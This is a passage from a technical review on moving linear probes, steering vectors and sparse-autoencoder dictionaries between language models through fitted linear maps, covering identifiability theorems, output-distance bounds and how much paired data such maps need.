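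Even a rotation can turn a sparse probe, which uses only a few of the *d* coordinates (neurons) and is therefore easy to interpret, into one that uses many. The probe in the worked example reads one neuron in model 1 and two in model 2. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) proves that almost every invertible linear map turns a sparse linear function into one that uses all the coordinates. The paper is about medical statistics, where analysts use a network's representation of a scan or a patient file to correct for differences between treatment groups. It concludes that methods that look for a few important coordinates, such as the lasso and decision trees, assume a sparsity that the representation gives no reason to expect. Likewise, an audit's claim about what "neuron 1,024" does applies to one particular model, and a linear map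 to another model gives no reason to expect the same neuron there. The paper also shows that invertible linear maps preserve the smoothness of a function and the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and it recommends neural networks because they can exploit both properties.

### Models of different widths

When the two models have different widths, *M* is rectangular and has no inverse. The steering rule still works, because it needs only the forward map. The probe rule needs a reverse map that predicts model 1's activations from model 2's:

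h1 ≈ N h2 + e.

Substituting this into the probe's formula gives w2 = Nᵀ w1 and b2 = b1 + w1·e. If N is the exact inverse of M, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

Sadeghi and Becker fit the forward and reverse maps separately. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains them together and penalises them when mapping an activation to the other model and back does not recover it. The penalty matters because the dot product of the moved probe and the moved steering vector is w1·(N M v1), which equals w1·v1 only if the round trip preserves v1's component along w1. Separate fits to noisy data usually do not preserve it. In one dimension, the two fitted slopes multiply to the square of the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.7 the moved vector raises the moved probe's score by only 49% of the original amount.

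A round trip from the smaller model to the larger one and back can in principle be perfect, but the reverse trip must lose some dimensions. Chen and colleagues measured how much each trip raised next-token prediction loss for pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma models. Trips starting in the smaller model raised the loss by less than 1% in every pair. Trips starting in the larger model raised it by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma.

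Chen and colleagues' steering method also uses one vector as both probe and steering vector. It measures how much of the language direction an activation contains, then adds or removes enough to reach a target level. They applied the forward map to the vector, rescaled it to length one and recomputed the target level in the new model. This differs from the intervention in the original model unless the map is a rotation with uniform stretching, so some of the lost effect could come from the method rather than from a difference between the models.

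### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which researchers then try to interpret. It has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, and the decoder adds up the entries to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(E h + p), ĥ = D z + q,

where σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Each row of *E* is a probe, and each column of *D* is a displacement that the corresponding entry contributes. The rows therefore move by M⁻ᵀ and the columns by *M*, which gives E2 = E1 M⁻¹ and D2 = M D1. The encoder's bias changes as a probe's does, to p2 = p1 − E2 c. The decoder's bias *q* is a position in the space, so it moves like an activation, to M q1 + c.

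After these changes, the same entries are active with the same strengths on every text, but the errors change. If the original autoencoder's error on an activation is *r*, the moved one's error is M r. In the worked example, an error of (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), so its squared length rises from 1 to 4, while the squared length of an error of (0, 1) rises only from 1 to 2. Training minimises the total squared error, so an autoencoder trained from scratch on model 2 would weight these errors differently and might learn a different dictionary.

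For models of different widths, Chen and colleagues use the reverse map for the encoder and the forward map for the decoder. An autoencoder moved from a small model can detect and write only as many independent directions as the small model has dimensions. The share of variance it failed to explain rose from 21% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 42% in the 9-billion-parameter one, and from 11% to 39% between the two GPT-2 models. With the Pythia models, training that started from a moved autoencoder still reached high accuracy with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

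### Steering at the final layer and below it

At the final layer, the theorem supplies everything that steering needs. Embeddings move by *M* and unembedding differences by M⁻ᵀ, so for a pair of tokens whose unembeddings differ by *u*,

(f1 + v1)·u1 = M(f1 + v1)·(M⁻ᵀ u1) = (f2 + v2)·u2.

For every steering vector at every strength, the log-odds of every pair of tokens agree, so the output probabilities do too. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this familiar invariance to choose coordinates in which embeddings and unembeddings share one space.

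The earlier toy models with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "car" illustrate this rule. The map from model 1 to model 2 had rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and one input had the embedding (2, 1) in model 1 and (3, 1) in model 2. Adding the steering vector (−1, 1) in model 1 gives (1, 2), which swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", to about 27% and 73%. The map sends this vector to (0, 1), and adding that in model 2 gives (3, 2) and the same probabilities. Adding (−1, 1) unchanged in model 2 would give 12% for "cat" and 87% for "dog".

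At an intermediate layer, the steered activation still has to pass through the layers above. Write T1 and T2 for everything that the two models compute after the layer in question. Steering transfers exactly only if

T2(M(h1 + v1) + c) = T1(h1 + v1).

Equal outputs on ordinary text guarantee this equation only for v1 = 0, because steering may produce activations that no ordinary text produces. A probe doesn't need the equation to hold, because its output depends only on the activation, not on what the model does with it afterwards. This may be partly why steering vectors generally kept less of their effect than probes did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, although they point out that errors in the fitted maps could also explain part of the loss.

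### A guarantee for maps that are only approximate

*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) studies what an imperfect map between encoders still guarantees. An encoder, such as BERT, turns texts into vectors, and people typically train a small linear classifier on those vectors for each task. The paper measures how badly one encoder fits another as the largest error on any possible text after applying the best affine map (an invertible linear map plus an offset).

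For a probe, the main bound limits how much the score can change when the probe is moved. Suppose that N h2 + e is always within ε of h1. The moved probe's score then differs from the original score by w1·(h1 − N h2 − e), which is at most ε times the length of w1. With ε = 0.1 and weights of length 2, no score changes by more than 0.2, so the decision can change only for texts that scored within 0.2 of the threshold. The paper proves the corresponding bound for classifiers with several classes.

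To move a probe from model 1 to model 2, we need a linear map that predicts model 1's activations well from model 2's. A good fit in the other direction is not enough. Suppose model 1's activations fill two dimensions, (a, b), while model 2 keeps only the first number, so its activations are (a, 0). A linear map can predict model 2's activations perfectly from model 1's, but a probe that reads *b* has no counterpart in model 2, and the map sends a steering vector along *b* to zero. The paper proves that one encoder's vectors can perfectly predict another's only if they span at least as many dimensions.

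The bound also depends on the length of the probe's weights, because large weights magnify small errors in the map. A further theorem in the paper covers all classifiers at once, but it has little practical use. Its measure of misfit allows any rescaling of the encoder being matched, so unless the fit is perfect, rescaling can make the error arbitrarily large, and the bound becomes infinite.

The experiments compared ELECTRA, RoBERTa and 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. Encoders that fitted each other better generally supported more similar classifiers. On a sentiment task, the correlation between the worst-case error of the map and the disagreement of the classifiers was 0.55, but the rank correlation was only 0.08. A few badly matched pairs may produce most of the 0.55 correlation. If so, the quality of the fit does little to predict which of two reasonably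 good maps will transfer a classifier better.

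## Models whose outputs are close but not equal

The theorem assumes that two models have equal outputs, which is almost never true of separately trained models. It would still be useful in practice if nearly equal outputs guaranteed that the models' embeddings were nearly linearly related. Early experiments gave some reason to hope for this, but later work proved that the guarantee fails under the most common measure of closeness and holds under a much stricter one.

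### Early experiments

Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and measured how close their embeddings came to a linear relation. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two models' embeddings of the same inputs. CCA finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which the embeddings correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs in the same way. The mean of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two models' embeddings, and 0 if they are linearly unrelated.

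The first experiment was designed to meet the theorem's premises. A small network assigned points in the plane to 18 classes, and two new networks of the same design learned to reproduce its labels. The mean correlation between their two-dimensional embeddings reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In the second experiment, networks with 64-dimensional embeddings learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs from CIFAR-10. The correlation rose during training and was higher with more data and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192).

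The third experiment compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations, so Roeder and colleagues first reduced each model's activations to between 16 and 768 principal components. The last layers of the four models correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the four models have different widths.

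These trends are encouraging, but Roeder and colleagues did not report how close the models' outputs were. More data and larger networks may make both outputs and embeddings more similar across models without one causing the other. For GPT-2, the measure also left out directions in which the activations vary little, and a probe may rely on such a direction.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

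The usual measure of the difference between two models' outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input *x* it is

Σ p1(y | x) · log( p1(y | x) / p2(y | x) ), with the sum running over every token *y*,

and one averages this over inputs. It is zero only if the models agree exactly. Each term is weighted by the token's probability, so two models can disagree greatly about unlikely tokens at almost no cost. If model 1 gives a token a probability of one in a million and model 2 gives it one in a billion, the term for that token is only about 0.000007, although the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. The proof of the exact theorem, by contrast, uses the log-ratios of tokens without any such weights.

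*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that models with nearly equal outputs need not have linearly related embeddings. For any width *d* of at least 2 and any vocabulary of at least *d* + 1 tokens, there are pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence between them whose embeddings are not related by any linear map.

The construction starts with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length, ρ, and point in different directions. Each input's embedding is closer in angle to one token's unembedding than to any other, and this token is the model's prediction. The second model has the same unembeddings, permuted among the tokens. Each input's embedding moves with its predicted token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's unembedding. As ρ grows with the embeddings held fixed, both models assign the same predicted token a probability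 that tends to 1, so the divergence at each input tends to zero.

An example with two dimensions and four tokens shows how this affects a probe. Each text below has one predicted next token, whose unembedding is ρ times the text's embedding. Model 2 swaps the positions of "dog" and "bus".

| Predicted token | Embedding in model 1 | Embedding in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
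| dog | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| bus | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

With ρ = 3, both models give the predicted token a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence is 0.13. With ρ = 10, the probability is 99.99% and the divergence is 0.0005. But no linear map relates the two models' embeddings at any ρ, because a linear map that leaves (1, 0) in place must also leave (−1, 0) in place, and the text for "dog" moves from (−1, 0) to (0, −1).

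In model 1, the probe w = (−1, 1) separates animals from vehicles, with scores of 1 and −1. In model 2, the two animals lie opposite each other, and so do the two vehicles. Any linear probe therefore gives animals and vehicles the same average score and cannot separate them. The probe from model 1 has no counterpart in model 2, although the two models' outputs are almost identical.

The paper simulated a larger case in two dimensions, with unembeddings evenly spaced around a circle and then permuted.

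| Length of unembeddings (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, while the embeddings remain linearly unrelated throughout.

The construction requires models that are confident about nearly every input. The published proof shows that the divergence vanishes at each input and concludes that the average vanishes too. This holds for a finite set of inputs, but can fail when inputs fill the space up to the boundary between two tokens. Near the boundary, the models still give the two tokens similar probabilities, and the permutation may move those tokens apart. As ρ grows, the divergence at such inputs grows as fast as the inputs become rarer.

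Language models are often unsure of the next token, so they do not fit the construction exactly. The paper argues that the underlying problem can still arise, because often only a few next tokens are plausible. The KL divergence then only weakly constrains the log-ratios of the other tokens.

### Models with nearly perfect loss

As a corollary, if every input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss without their embeddings being linearly related. Training loss here is the average of −log p(y | x) over the correct answers. In the four-token case with ρ = 10, both models have a loss of about 0.0001. Better training alone therefore does not guarantee that two classifiers will converge on the same embeddings. The corollary does not directly cover ordinary text, where the same opening words can continue in several ways and so the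 loss cannot reach zero.

The paper looked for the effect in trained image classifiers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with embeddings of only two dimensions. The embeddings of each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters differed between training runs. In one run the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

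However, the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.13, which is not small. The experiment shows that models with similar losses can arrange their classes differently, but it does not give a trained pair with nearly equal outputs and unrelated embeddings. Two dimensions also force ten clusters into something like a ring, where each has only two neighbours, so reordering may be less of a problem in models with thousands of dimensions.

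### A stricter distance that gives a guarantee

The same paper defines a distance between output distributions, the log-likelihood variance distance, that does limit how far the embeddings can differ. This distance gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones.

Choose a reference token y0. For every other token *y*, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y0 | x). Each model has its own ψ, and dividing by it puts the two models on a common scale. Then compute the standard deviation across inputs of

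log p1(y | x) / ψ1(y) − log p2(y | x) / ψ2(y),

and do the same with y0 in place of *y* in the two numerators. The largest value over all tokens is the first part of the distance. The second part exchanges the roles of inputs and tokens, and the distance is the larger of the two. (Two further terms compare the models' ψ values directly. They ensure that the distance is zero only for identical distributions, and the experiments gave them a weight of just 0.00001.)

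The guarantee also requires a measure of how much the embeddings differ. The paper takes the dot products of each embedding with *d* unembedding differences, which gives the log-ratios of *d* tokens' probabilities to the reference token's. It standardises these log-ratios and computes the matrix of their covariances between the two models. The dissimilarity is 1 minus the average singular value of that matrix. It ranges from 0, when an invertible linear map with an offset relates the embeddings exactly, to 1, when the two models' log-ratios have no linear relation. An analogous measure applies to the unembeddings.

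The main theorem states that if the distance between the output distributions is at most ε, both dissimilarities are at most 2dε. It requires a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition and a distance that covers every token except one.

Since the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings, but 1/8,192, or about 0.00012, at d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. Guaranteeing a dissimilarity of at most 0.1 at that width would require an ε of about 0.000012. The paper also shows that a distance of ε implies that the two models' log-ratios for each token correlate at 1 − 2ε² or more across inputs. With ε = 0.00012, the correlation is above 0.99999997 even for the token on which the models agree least. Separately trained language models are very unlikely to agree so closely.

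The bound is loose, so models that miss this target may still have similar embeddings. In the paper's experiments, the dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound, and the two seemed related even where the bound was uninformative. The paper conjectures that a tighter bound exists and that computing the distance requires only a sufficiently diverse subset of tokens. The new distance also detects the failure that the KL divergence misses. In the simulation with permuted unembeddings, the distance stayed at about 1.32 for every ρ, and the dissimilarity stayed above 0.999. For the two CIFAR-10 models, the distance was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply.

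### Larger networks

Another experiment in the paper supports the trend that Roeder and colleagues found. Networks classified points in the plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. For each setting, 20 networks were trained from different random starting points, and those with an accuracy above 90% were kept. As the hidden layers grew from 16 to 256 units, both the distance between output distributions and the dissimilarity of the embeddings fell on average and varied less between pairs of networks.

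This experiment enlarged only the hidden layers and kept the embeddings two-dimensional. Larger language models usually also have wider embeddings, and the bound 2dε weakens as *d* increases. The experiment therefore suggests that larger networks tend to find similar solutions, but it does not show that the guarantee becomes easier to meet as language models grow.

### Near-identifiability in the middle layers

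The results so far concern the final layer. In March 2026, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* gave a result for earlier layers. It guarantees a rigid map (a rotation or reflection plus an offset) that holds only approximately.

Split a network at the layer of interest into a lower part *f*, which computes the activation, and an upper part *g*, which turns the activation into the output. The theorem assumes that any two models with the best possible loss compute the same outputs. It also assumes that *g* is smooth and invertible and that it stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby activations by at most a factor of 1 + L. Mathematicians call this last property local bi-Lipschitz continuity. Under these conditions, some rigid map brings the activations of the two models to within

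ε = C · √(2L + L²)

of each other on essentially every input, where *C* depends on the number of dimensions and on another constant, but not on *L*. (This ε is a distance between activations, unlike the ε in the previous bound.)

The proof applies the upper part of the first model, then the inverse of the upper part of the second. Since both models produce the same output, this composition maps each activation in the first model to the corresponding activation in the second. Neither upper part distorts distances much, so the composition doesn't either. Known results in geometry show that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid one.

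The bound grows quickly for small distortions. The square root is already 0.14 at L = 0.01, a distortion of 1%, and rises to 0.46 at L = 0.1 and 1.73 at L = 1. The condition on *L* also rules out the earlier cube-root example, because a cube root magnifies small differences without limit near zero, so no finite *L* satisfies the condition.

The most direct test used pairs of small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, trained on handwritten digits. Their design allowed *L* to be controlled, and pairs with a smaller *L* had a better rigid fit between the two models. The paper then compared independently trained public models, using rigid maps that could also scale all coordinates by the same factor. The table gives the average error of the best map of each kind, as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space. The simplest kind can only reorder the coordinates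 and flip their signs.

| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders (images), first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders (images), second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The Pythia models have about three times the error of the masked autoencoders, although the paper calls Pythia's linear alignment excellent. A linear map removes 40% of the error left after reordering for Pythia, compared with about 80% for the autoencoders. The paper presents the Pythia result as a test of Roeder and colleagues' linear theorem, and tests the new rigid bound on the image models.

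The paper proposes a way to find most of the map between two models without running the same texts through both. Independent component analysis is applied to each model separately to find axes along which its activations are as statistically independent as possible. In theory, the two models' axes then match except for their order and signs. For Pythia, this method closed only 25% of the gap between reordering and the best rigid map, so paired data remain much more informative.

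The theorem's assumptions are doubtful for language models. It requires the two models to have equal outputs, and the paper leaves imperfect training and finite data for later work. "Near" therefore describes the match between the activations, and the guarantee does not cover models whose outputs are merely close. The paper also acknowledges that the condition on *L* is hard to test. It argues that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, which makes a moderate *L* plausible but does not give its value for any particular model.

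The proof also requires *g* to be invertible, and *g* has no inverse if the upper layers of a language model discard some of the information in a middle layer. A probe might rely on that discarded information, for example a feature of the text that is irrelevant to predicting the next token.

### What similar loss implies in practice

Similar losses are weaker evidence that two models' outputs are close than a small KL divergence is, because two models can have the same average loss while doing well on different texts. Suppose model 1 gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 90% on half of the texts and 10% on the rest, while model 2 does the reverse. Both have a loss of 1.20, but the KL divergence between them is 1.76. Similar losses alone therefore don't establish that two models' outputs agree on individual texts, let alone that a linear map relates their activations.

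A small KL divergence on a set of texts shows that the models make similar predictions there, but not that a probe for one model has any counterpart in the other. With access to all the logits, one can also compare the log-ratios of unlikely tokens. This check is more relevant, but at realistic widths the available bound is too weak to make it a guarantee.

A tool can transfer even when the models' outputs differ greatly. In the four-token case, the KL divergence from model 1 with ρ = 10 to model 1 with ρ = 1 is about 0.63, yet the two versions have identical embeddings and every final-layer probe works on both unchanged. The swapped pair at ρ = 10 has a divergence more than a thousand times smaller, but the probe for animals cannot be transferred between those two models. Finding out whether a tool will transfer requires comparing the models' activations and testing the transferred tool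 on the target model.

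## Estimating the map and how much paired data it takes

The rules for moving probes and steering vectors assume a known map, but in practice one has to estimate it from the two models' activations on the same texts.

If h2 = M h1 + c holds exactly, d + 1 texts in general position are enough to find *M* and *c*, where *d* is the models' width. Subtracting one text's activations from those of the other *d* texts removes *c*. If the differences in model 1 are the columns of a matrix D1, and the matching differences in model 2 are the columns of D2, then D2 = M D1. General position means that D1 has an inverse, so M = D2 D1⁻¹, and *c* follows from any one text. At a width of 4,096, *M* has 16.8 million entries, but 4,097 texts are enough because each supplies 4,096 equations, one for every coordinate of model 2's activation.

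### The error of a noisy fit

A linear map doesn't fit real activations exactly. For one coordinate of the target, let σ² be the variance that remains after the best possible linear prediction from the source. The unpredicted part is whatever model 2 computes in that coordinate that is not a linear function of model 1's activation. Statisticians call it noise, but it need not be random.

Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the *n* texts. Leave out the offset for simplicity, and let H1 be the matrix whose columns are the source activations. If ε lists the noise on each text, the fitted coefficients differ from the best ones by (H1 H1ᵀ)⁻¹ H1 ε. On a new text, this adds an average squared error of

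σ² · trace(Σ1 (H1 H1ᵀ)⁻¹),

where Σ1 is the covariance of the source activations. For independent Gaussian inputs, the average of (H1 H1ᵀ)⁻¹ is Σ1⁻¹ / (n − d − 1), so the added error averages

σ² d / (n − d − 1).

| Independent texts (*n*) | Added error at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.54 σ² |
| 8,193 | 1.00 σ² |
| 12,800 | 0.47 σ² |
| 45,000 | 0.10 σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.04 σ² |

A fit with barely more texts than dimensions is therefore very poor, and reducing the added error to a tenth of the noise takes about eleven texts per dimension. Suppose the best linear map would explain 60% of the target's variance (an R² of 0.60), so that σ² is the other 40%. A map fitted on 12,800 texts would explain 19 points less, or 41%, on new texts. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the formula is only a guide.

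### Why tokens from one text count for less

A text of 500 tokens gives 500 pairs of activations, but these are not independent samples, because they share a topic, a language and a style, and both models compute them from overlapping parts of the text. Ten thousand tokens from a cookery book provide little information about how to map activations on computer code.

A standard correction for grouped data gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose each text has *m* tokens, and that for two tokens of the same text the source activations correlate at ρx and the noise at ρe. The variance of a fitted coefficient is then about 1 + (m − 1)ρxρe times its variance with independent samples. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) fitted its maps on ten million tokens in passages of 512. If ρx were 0.3 and ρe were 0.1, the factor would be about 16, and the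 ten million tokens would be equivalent to about 600,000 independent ones.

Taking only the last token of each text avoids most of this problem. Sadeghi and Becker did this with 12,800 texts, but the texts were not fully independent because they came from 6,400 sentences, each used once in full and once cut off halfway.

When two models split text into different tokens, one must also decide which tokens to pair. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) paired each token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. The second model may have read a few more characters than the first, which adds noise. This mismatch does not arise at the last token of a text, where both models have read the same words.

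### Four ways to fit the map

The table compares four common methods for two models of width 4,096. H1 and H2 now hold the two models' activations with each model's mean subtracted, one text per column. For every method, the offset is the target's mean activation minus *M* times the source's mean activation.

| Method | Formula for *M* | Free parameters | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | H2 H1ᵀ (H1 H1ᵀ)⁻¹ | d² = 16.8 million | none, if the relation is linear |
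| Ridge regression | H2 H1ᵀ (H1 H1ᵀ + αI)⁻¹ | d², held back by the penalty α | shrinks directions in which the source varies little |
| Low-rank map with *k* = 256 | U2 B U1ᵀ | k² = 65,536 in *B* | deletes everything outside *k* directions |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | U Vᵀ, where U S Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of H2 H1ᵀ | d(d − 1)/2 = 8.4 million | allows no stretching |

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus α times the sum of the squared entries of *M*. This multiplies the least-squares coefficient for each principal direction of the source activations by s²/(s² + α), where s² is the sum of the squared activations along that direction. With α = 100, the coefficient shrinks by 1% if s² = 10,000, by half if s² = 100, and by 99% if s² = 1. A concept that rarely occurs in the fitting texts may well lie along a direction where s² is that small. Researchers usually choose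 α by the average prediction error on held-out texts, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

In the low-rank map, U1 and U2 hold the top *k* principal directions of each model, and the small matrix *B* connects them. *B* needs far less paired data than a full matrix, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly aligns low-rank subspaces when there are far fewer texts than dimensions. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used a low-rank map with ridge regression to move directions linked to harmful tool calls into larger models, for example from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to the 70-billion one. The map was fitted only on harmless requests, and k = 256 gave the best held-out prediction error for all three pairs of models. The map drops any part of a harm direction that lies outside the source model's top 256 principal directions on harmless text.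 *PRISM* then rescales the moved direction to length one, so its final length doesn't show how much was lost.

An orthogonal map cannot magnify noise in directions where the data are thin, which is partly why *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses orthogonal maps. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that an orthogonal map aligns two models closely when the dot products between activations are nearly the same in both models. When the dot products differ more, requiring the map to be orthogonal introduces error. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) notes that ridge regression can represent stretching that differs between directions, while Procrustes, which fits an orthogonal map, cannot.

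Even leaving out only the overall scale can weaken a transferred intervention. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studies how one model represents numbers in text and in images, and moves an intervention from one to the other. A fitted rotation recovered 72% of the destination's own effect, and adding a single scale factor raised this to 91%. Scale doesn't matter for probes judged by AUROC. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, Procrustes transferred probes about as well as ridge in ten of twelve cases and clearly worse in the other two.

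### How much paired data studies have used

Published studies differ widely in how much data they use. At the low end, *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fits least-squares maps between small models on 128 inputs. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) align 42 pairs of models using the last tokens of about a thousand conversations.

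| Study | Paired data | Pairs per dimension of the source |
|---|---|---|
| *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* | 128 inputs | 0.06 at width 2,048 |
| Sudakov and colleagues | up to 1,030 conversations, last token only | below 1 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | 12,800 texts, last token only | about 3 from Llama |
| Gorbett and Jana | 4,000 exam questions, 1.55 million token pairs | about 430 from Qwen |
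| Bello and colleagues | 10 million tokens | about 4,300 from Gemma-2-2B |

With 128 inputs, the data determine what the map does to at most 128 of the 2,048 source directions. In a retrieval test at the final layer, these maps still placed 70–97% of held-out inputs closest to the correct one of 32 target activations, compared with 3% by chance. A few well-chosen directions are enough to tell 32 inputs apart, so a map can pass this test and still be useless for a particular probe.

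Sudakov and colleagues compared several maps on the same small dataset. Separate linear regressions for each pair of layers reached retrieval scores of 0.54–0.63. Using one projection for all layers raised the scores to 0.69–0.76. Part of this gain may come from pooling the data from every layer, but this version also included a small nonlinear network. Their full method, which also mixes several source layers for each target layer, reached 0.81–0.85.

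Gorbett and Jana varied the amount of data used to fit a map from Olmo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B. The test error fell quickly between 100 and 1,000 examples, then stayed at about 0.86–0.87 up to 6,000. If these examples were as long as the exam questions in the table, which gave about 390 token pairs each, 1,000 of them gave about 390,000 pairs. By the formula above, the added error is then only about 0.01σ² (somewhat more, because the tokens are not independent), so we would expect a plateau. The remaining error is σ², which more data cannot reduce.

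The training error rose from 1.41 at 1,000 examples to 1.54 at 6,000. Such a rise is normal for a least-squares fit, whose training error tends towards σ² as data accumulate because the same coefficients have to fit more texts. The paper interprets the rise as overfitting, but overfitting would push the test error above the training error, and here the test error was well below it.

### Moving one probe is a single regression

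Anyone who wants to move just one probe can skip the matrix. Fitted by ridge regression, the reverse map *N* that the probe rule needs is

N = H1 H2ᵀ (H2 H2ᵀ + αI)⁻¹.

The moved probe is then

w2 = Nᵀ w1 = (H2 H2ᵀ + αI)⁻¹ H2 (H1ᵀ w1).

The last bracket, H1ᵀ w1, lists the source probe's scores on the *n* texts, with their mean subtracted. The whole expression is the ridge regression formula for predicting those scores from the target's activations. Moving the probe through the full map therefore gives the same weights as training a new probe to predict the old one's scores. Training the new probe requires estimating *d* numbers and a bias instead of *d*² numbers. The two methods also give the same weights with ordinary least squares, but not with Procrustes, whose constraint applies to all the coordinates jointly.

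This shortcut saves computation and storage but does not reduce the number of texts needed. Each coordinate of *N* was already a separate regression with *d* coefficients, and the score needs one such regression, so the formula for the added error still applies, with σ² now the unpredictable variance of the score. The shortcut also lets the owner of the source model share one score per text and keep the activations private, and α can be chosen for this probe rather than for the average coordinate.

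A steering vector has a similar shortcut. With a forward map fitted by ridge regression, M v1 = H2 a, where a = H1ᵀ (H1 H1ᵀ + αI)⁻¹ v1. The moved vector is thus a weighted sum of the target's activations, with one weight per text that depends only on model 1. A difference of means is also a weighted sum, with positive weights for texts that have the concept and negative weights for the others. If the original contrasting texts are available, one can run them through the target and compute the difference there without a map.

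### When new labels would do better

One can also train a new probe on the target with the original labelled texts, as long as the labels describe the texts. A moved probe is trained on no more labels than the new one would be, so it should do better only if the concept is easier to learn from the source model. This is most likely when the source is much larger, because larger models needed far fewer labels in Wu and Wei's experiments. With a thousand labels, it might therefore be better to train a probe on the large model and move it to the small one using unlabelled text, if the small model's activations contain the information.

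In other cases the labels are unavailable, perhaps because they belong to another company or came from private conversations that the operator has since deleted. Where the labels describe model 1's own behaviour, a probe moved to model 2 still predicts how model 1 would behave, and model 2 may behave differently. For example, the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer.

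Gorbett and Jana compared transferring a classifier through a map with training one on a few labels. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and trained a classifier on one model's vectors with a full set of labels. They then used Wikipedia articles and film reviews to fit a map from a second model's vectors to the first's, and gave the classifier the mapped vectors. For comparison, they trained classifiers on only 64 or 128 labelled texts. The table gives accuracies averaged over three pairs of models.

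| Task | Map from public text | 64 labels | 128 labels | Map from public text plus 128 task texts | Full labels, no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | 61% | 58% | 81% | 84% | 96% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 56% | 50% | 53% | 62% | 68% |
| Encyclopedia category (DBpedia) | 67% | 68% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| News topic (AG News) | 79% | 81% | 87% | 89% | 93% |

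On average, a map fitted on public text alone did about as well as 64 labels, and on three of the four tasks it did worse than 128. The paper concludes that such a map recovers most of the full accuracy, but this overstates the result for TREC and DBpedia, where it lost more than 30 points. Adding 128 texts from the task to the fitting data gained 7 to 29 points, and those texts need no labels. The data used to fit a map for a safety probe should therefore include unlabelled texts of the kind the probe will classify. When Gorbett and Jana fitted the map on the task's own training texts, the classifier lost less than 3 points in 15 of 16 comparisons, although some pairs lost 8 or more on MNLI.

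### Why a high R² can hide a failure

R² measures the fit over all the variance in the activations, but a probe may depend on a tiny part of it. Suppose model 1's activations have two coordinates, with variances of 199 and 1, and only the second, with 0.5% of the variance, carries the concept. A reverse map that predicts the first coordinate perfectly and outputs a constant for the second has an R² of 199/200, or 0.995. A moved probe that reads the second coordinate then gives every text the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

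What matters is w1·r, the amount by which the reverse map's error, r = h1 − N h2 − e, changes the probe's score. The average squared difference is

w1ᵀ R w1,

where *R* is the average of r rᵀ over texts. A given R² guarantees only that this difference is at most |w1|² (1 − R²) times the total variance of the activations. In the example, with weights of length 1, that limit is 0.005 × 200 = 1, which is the entire variance of the concept's coordinate.

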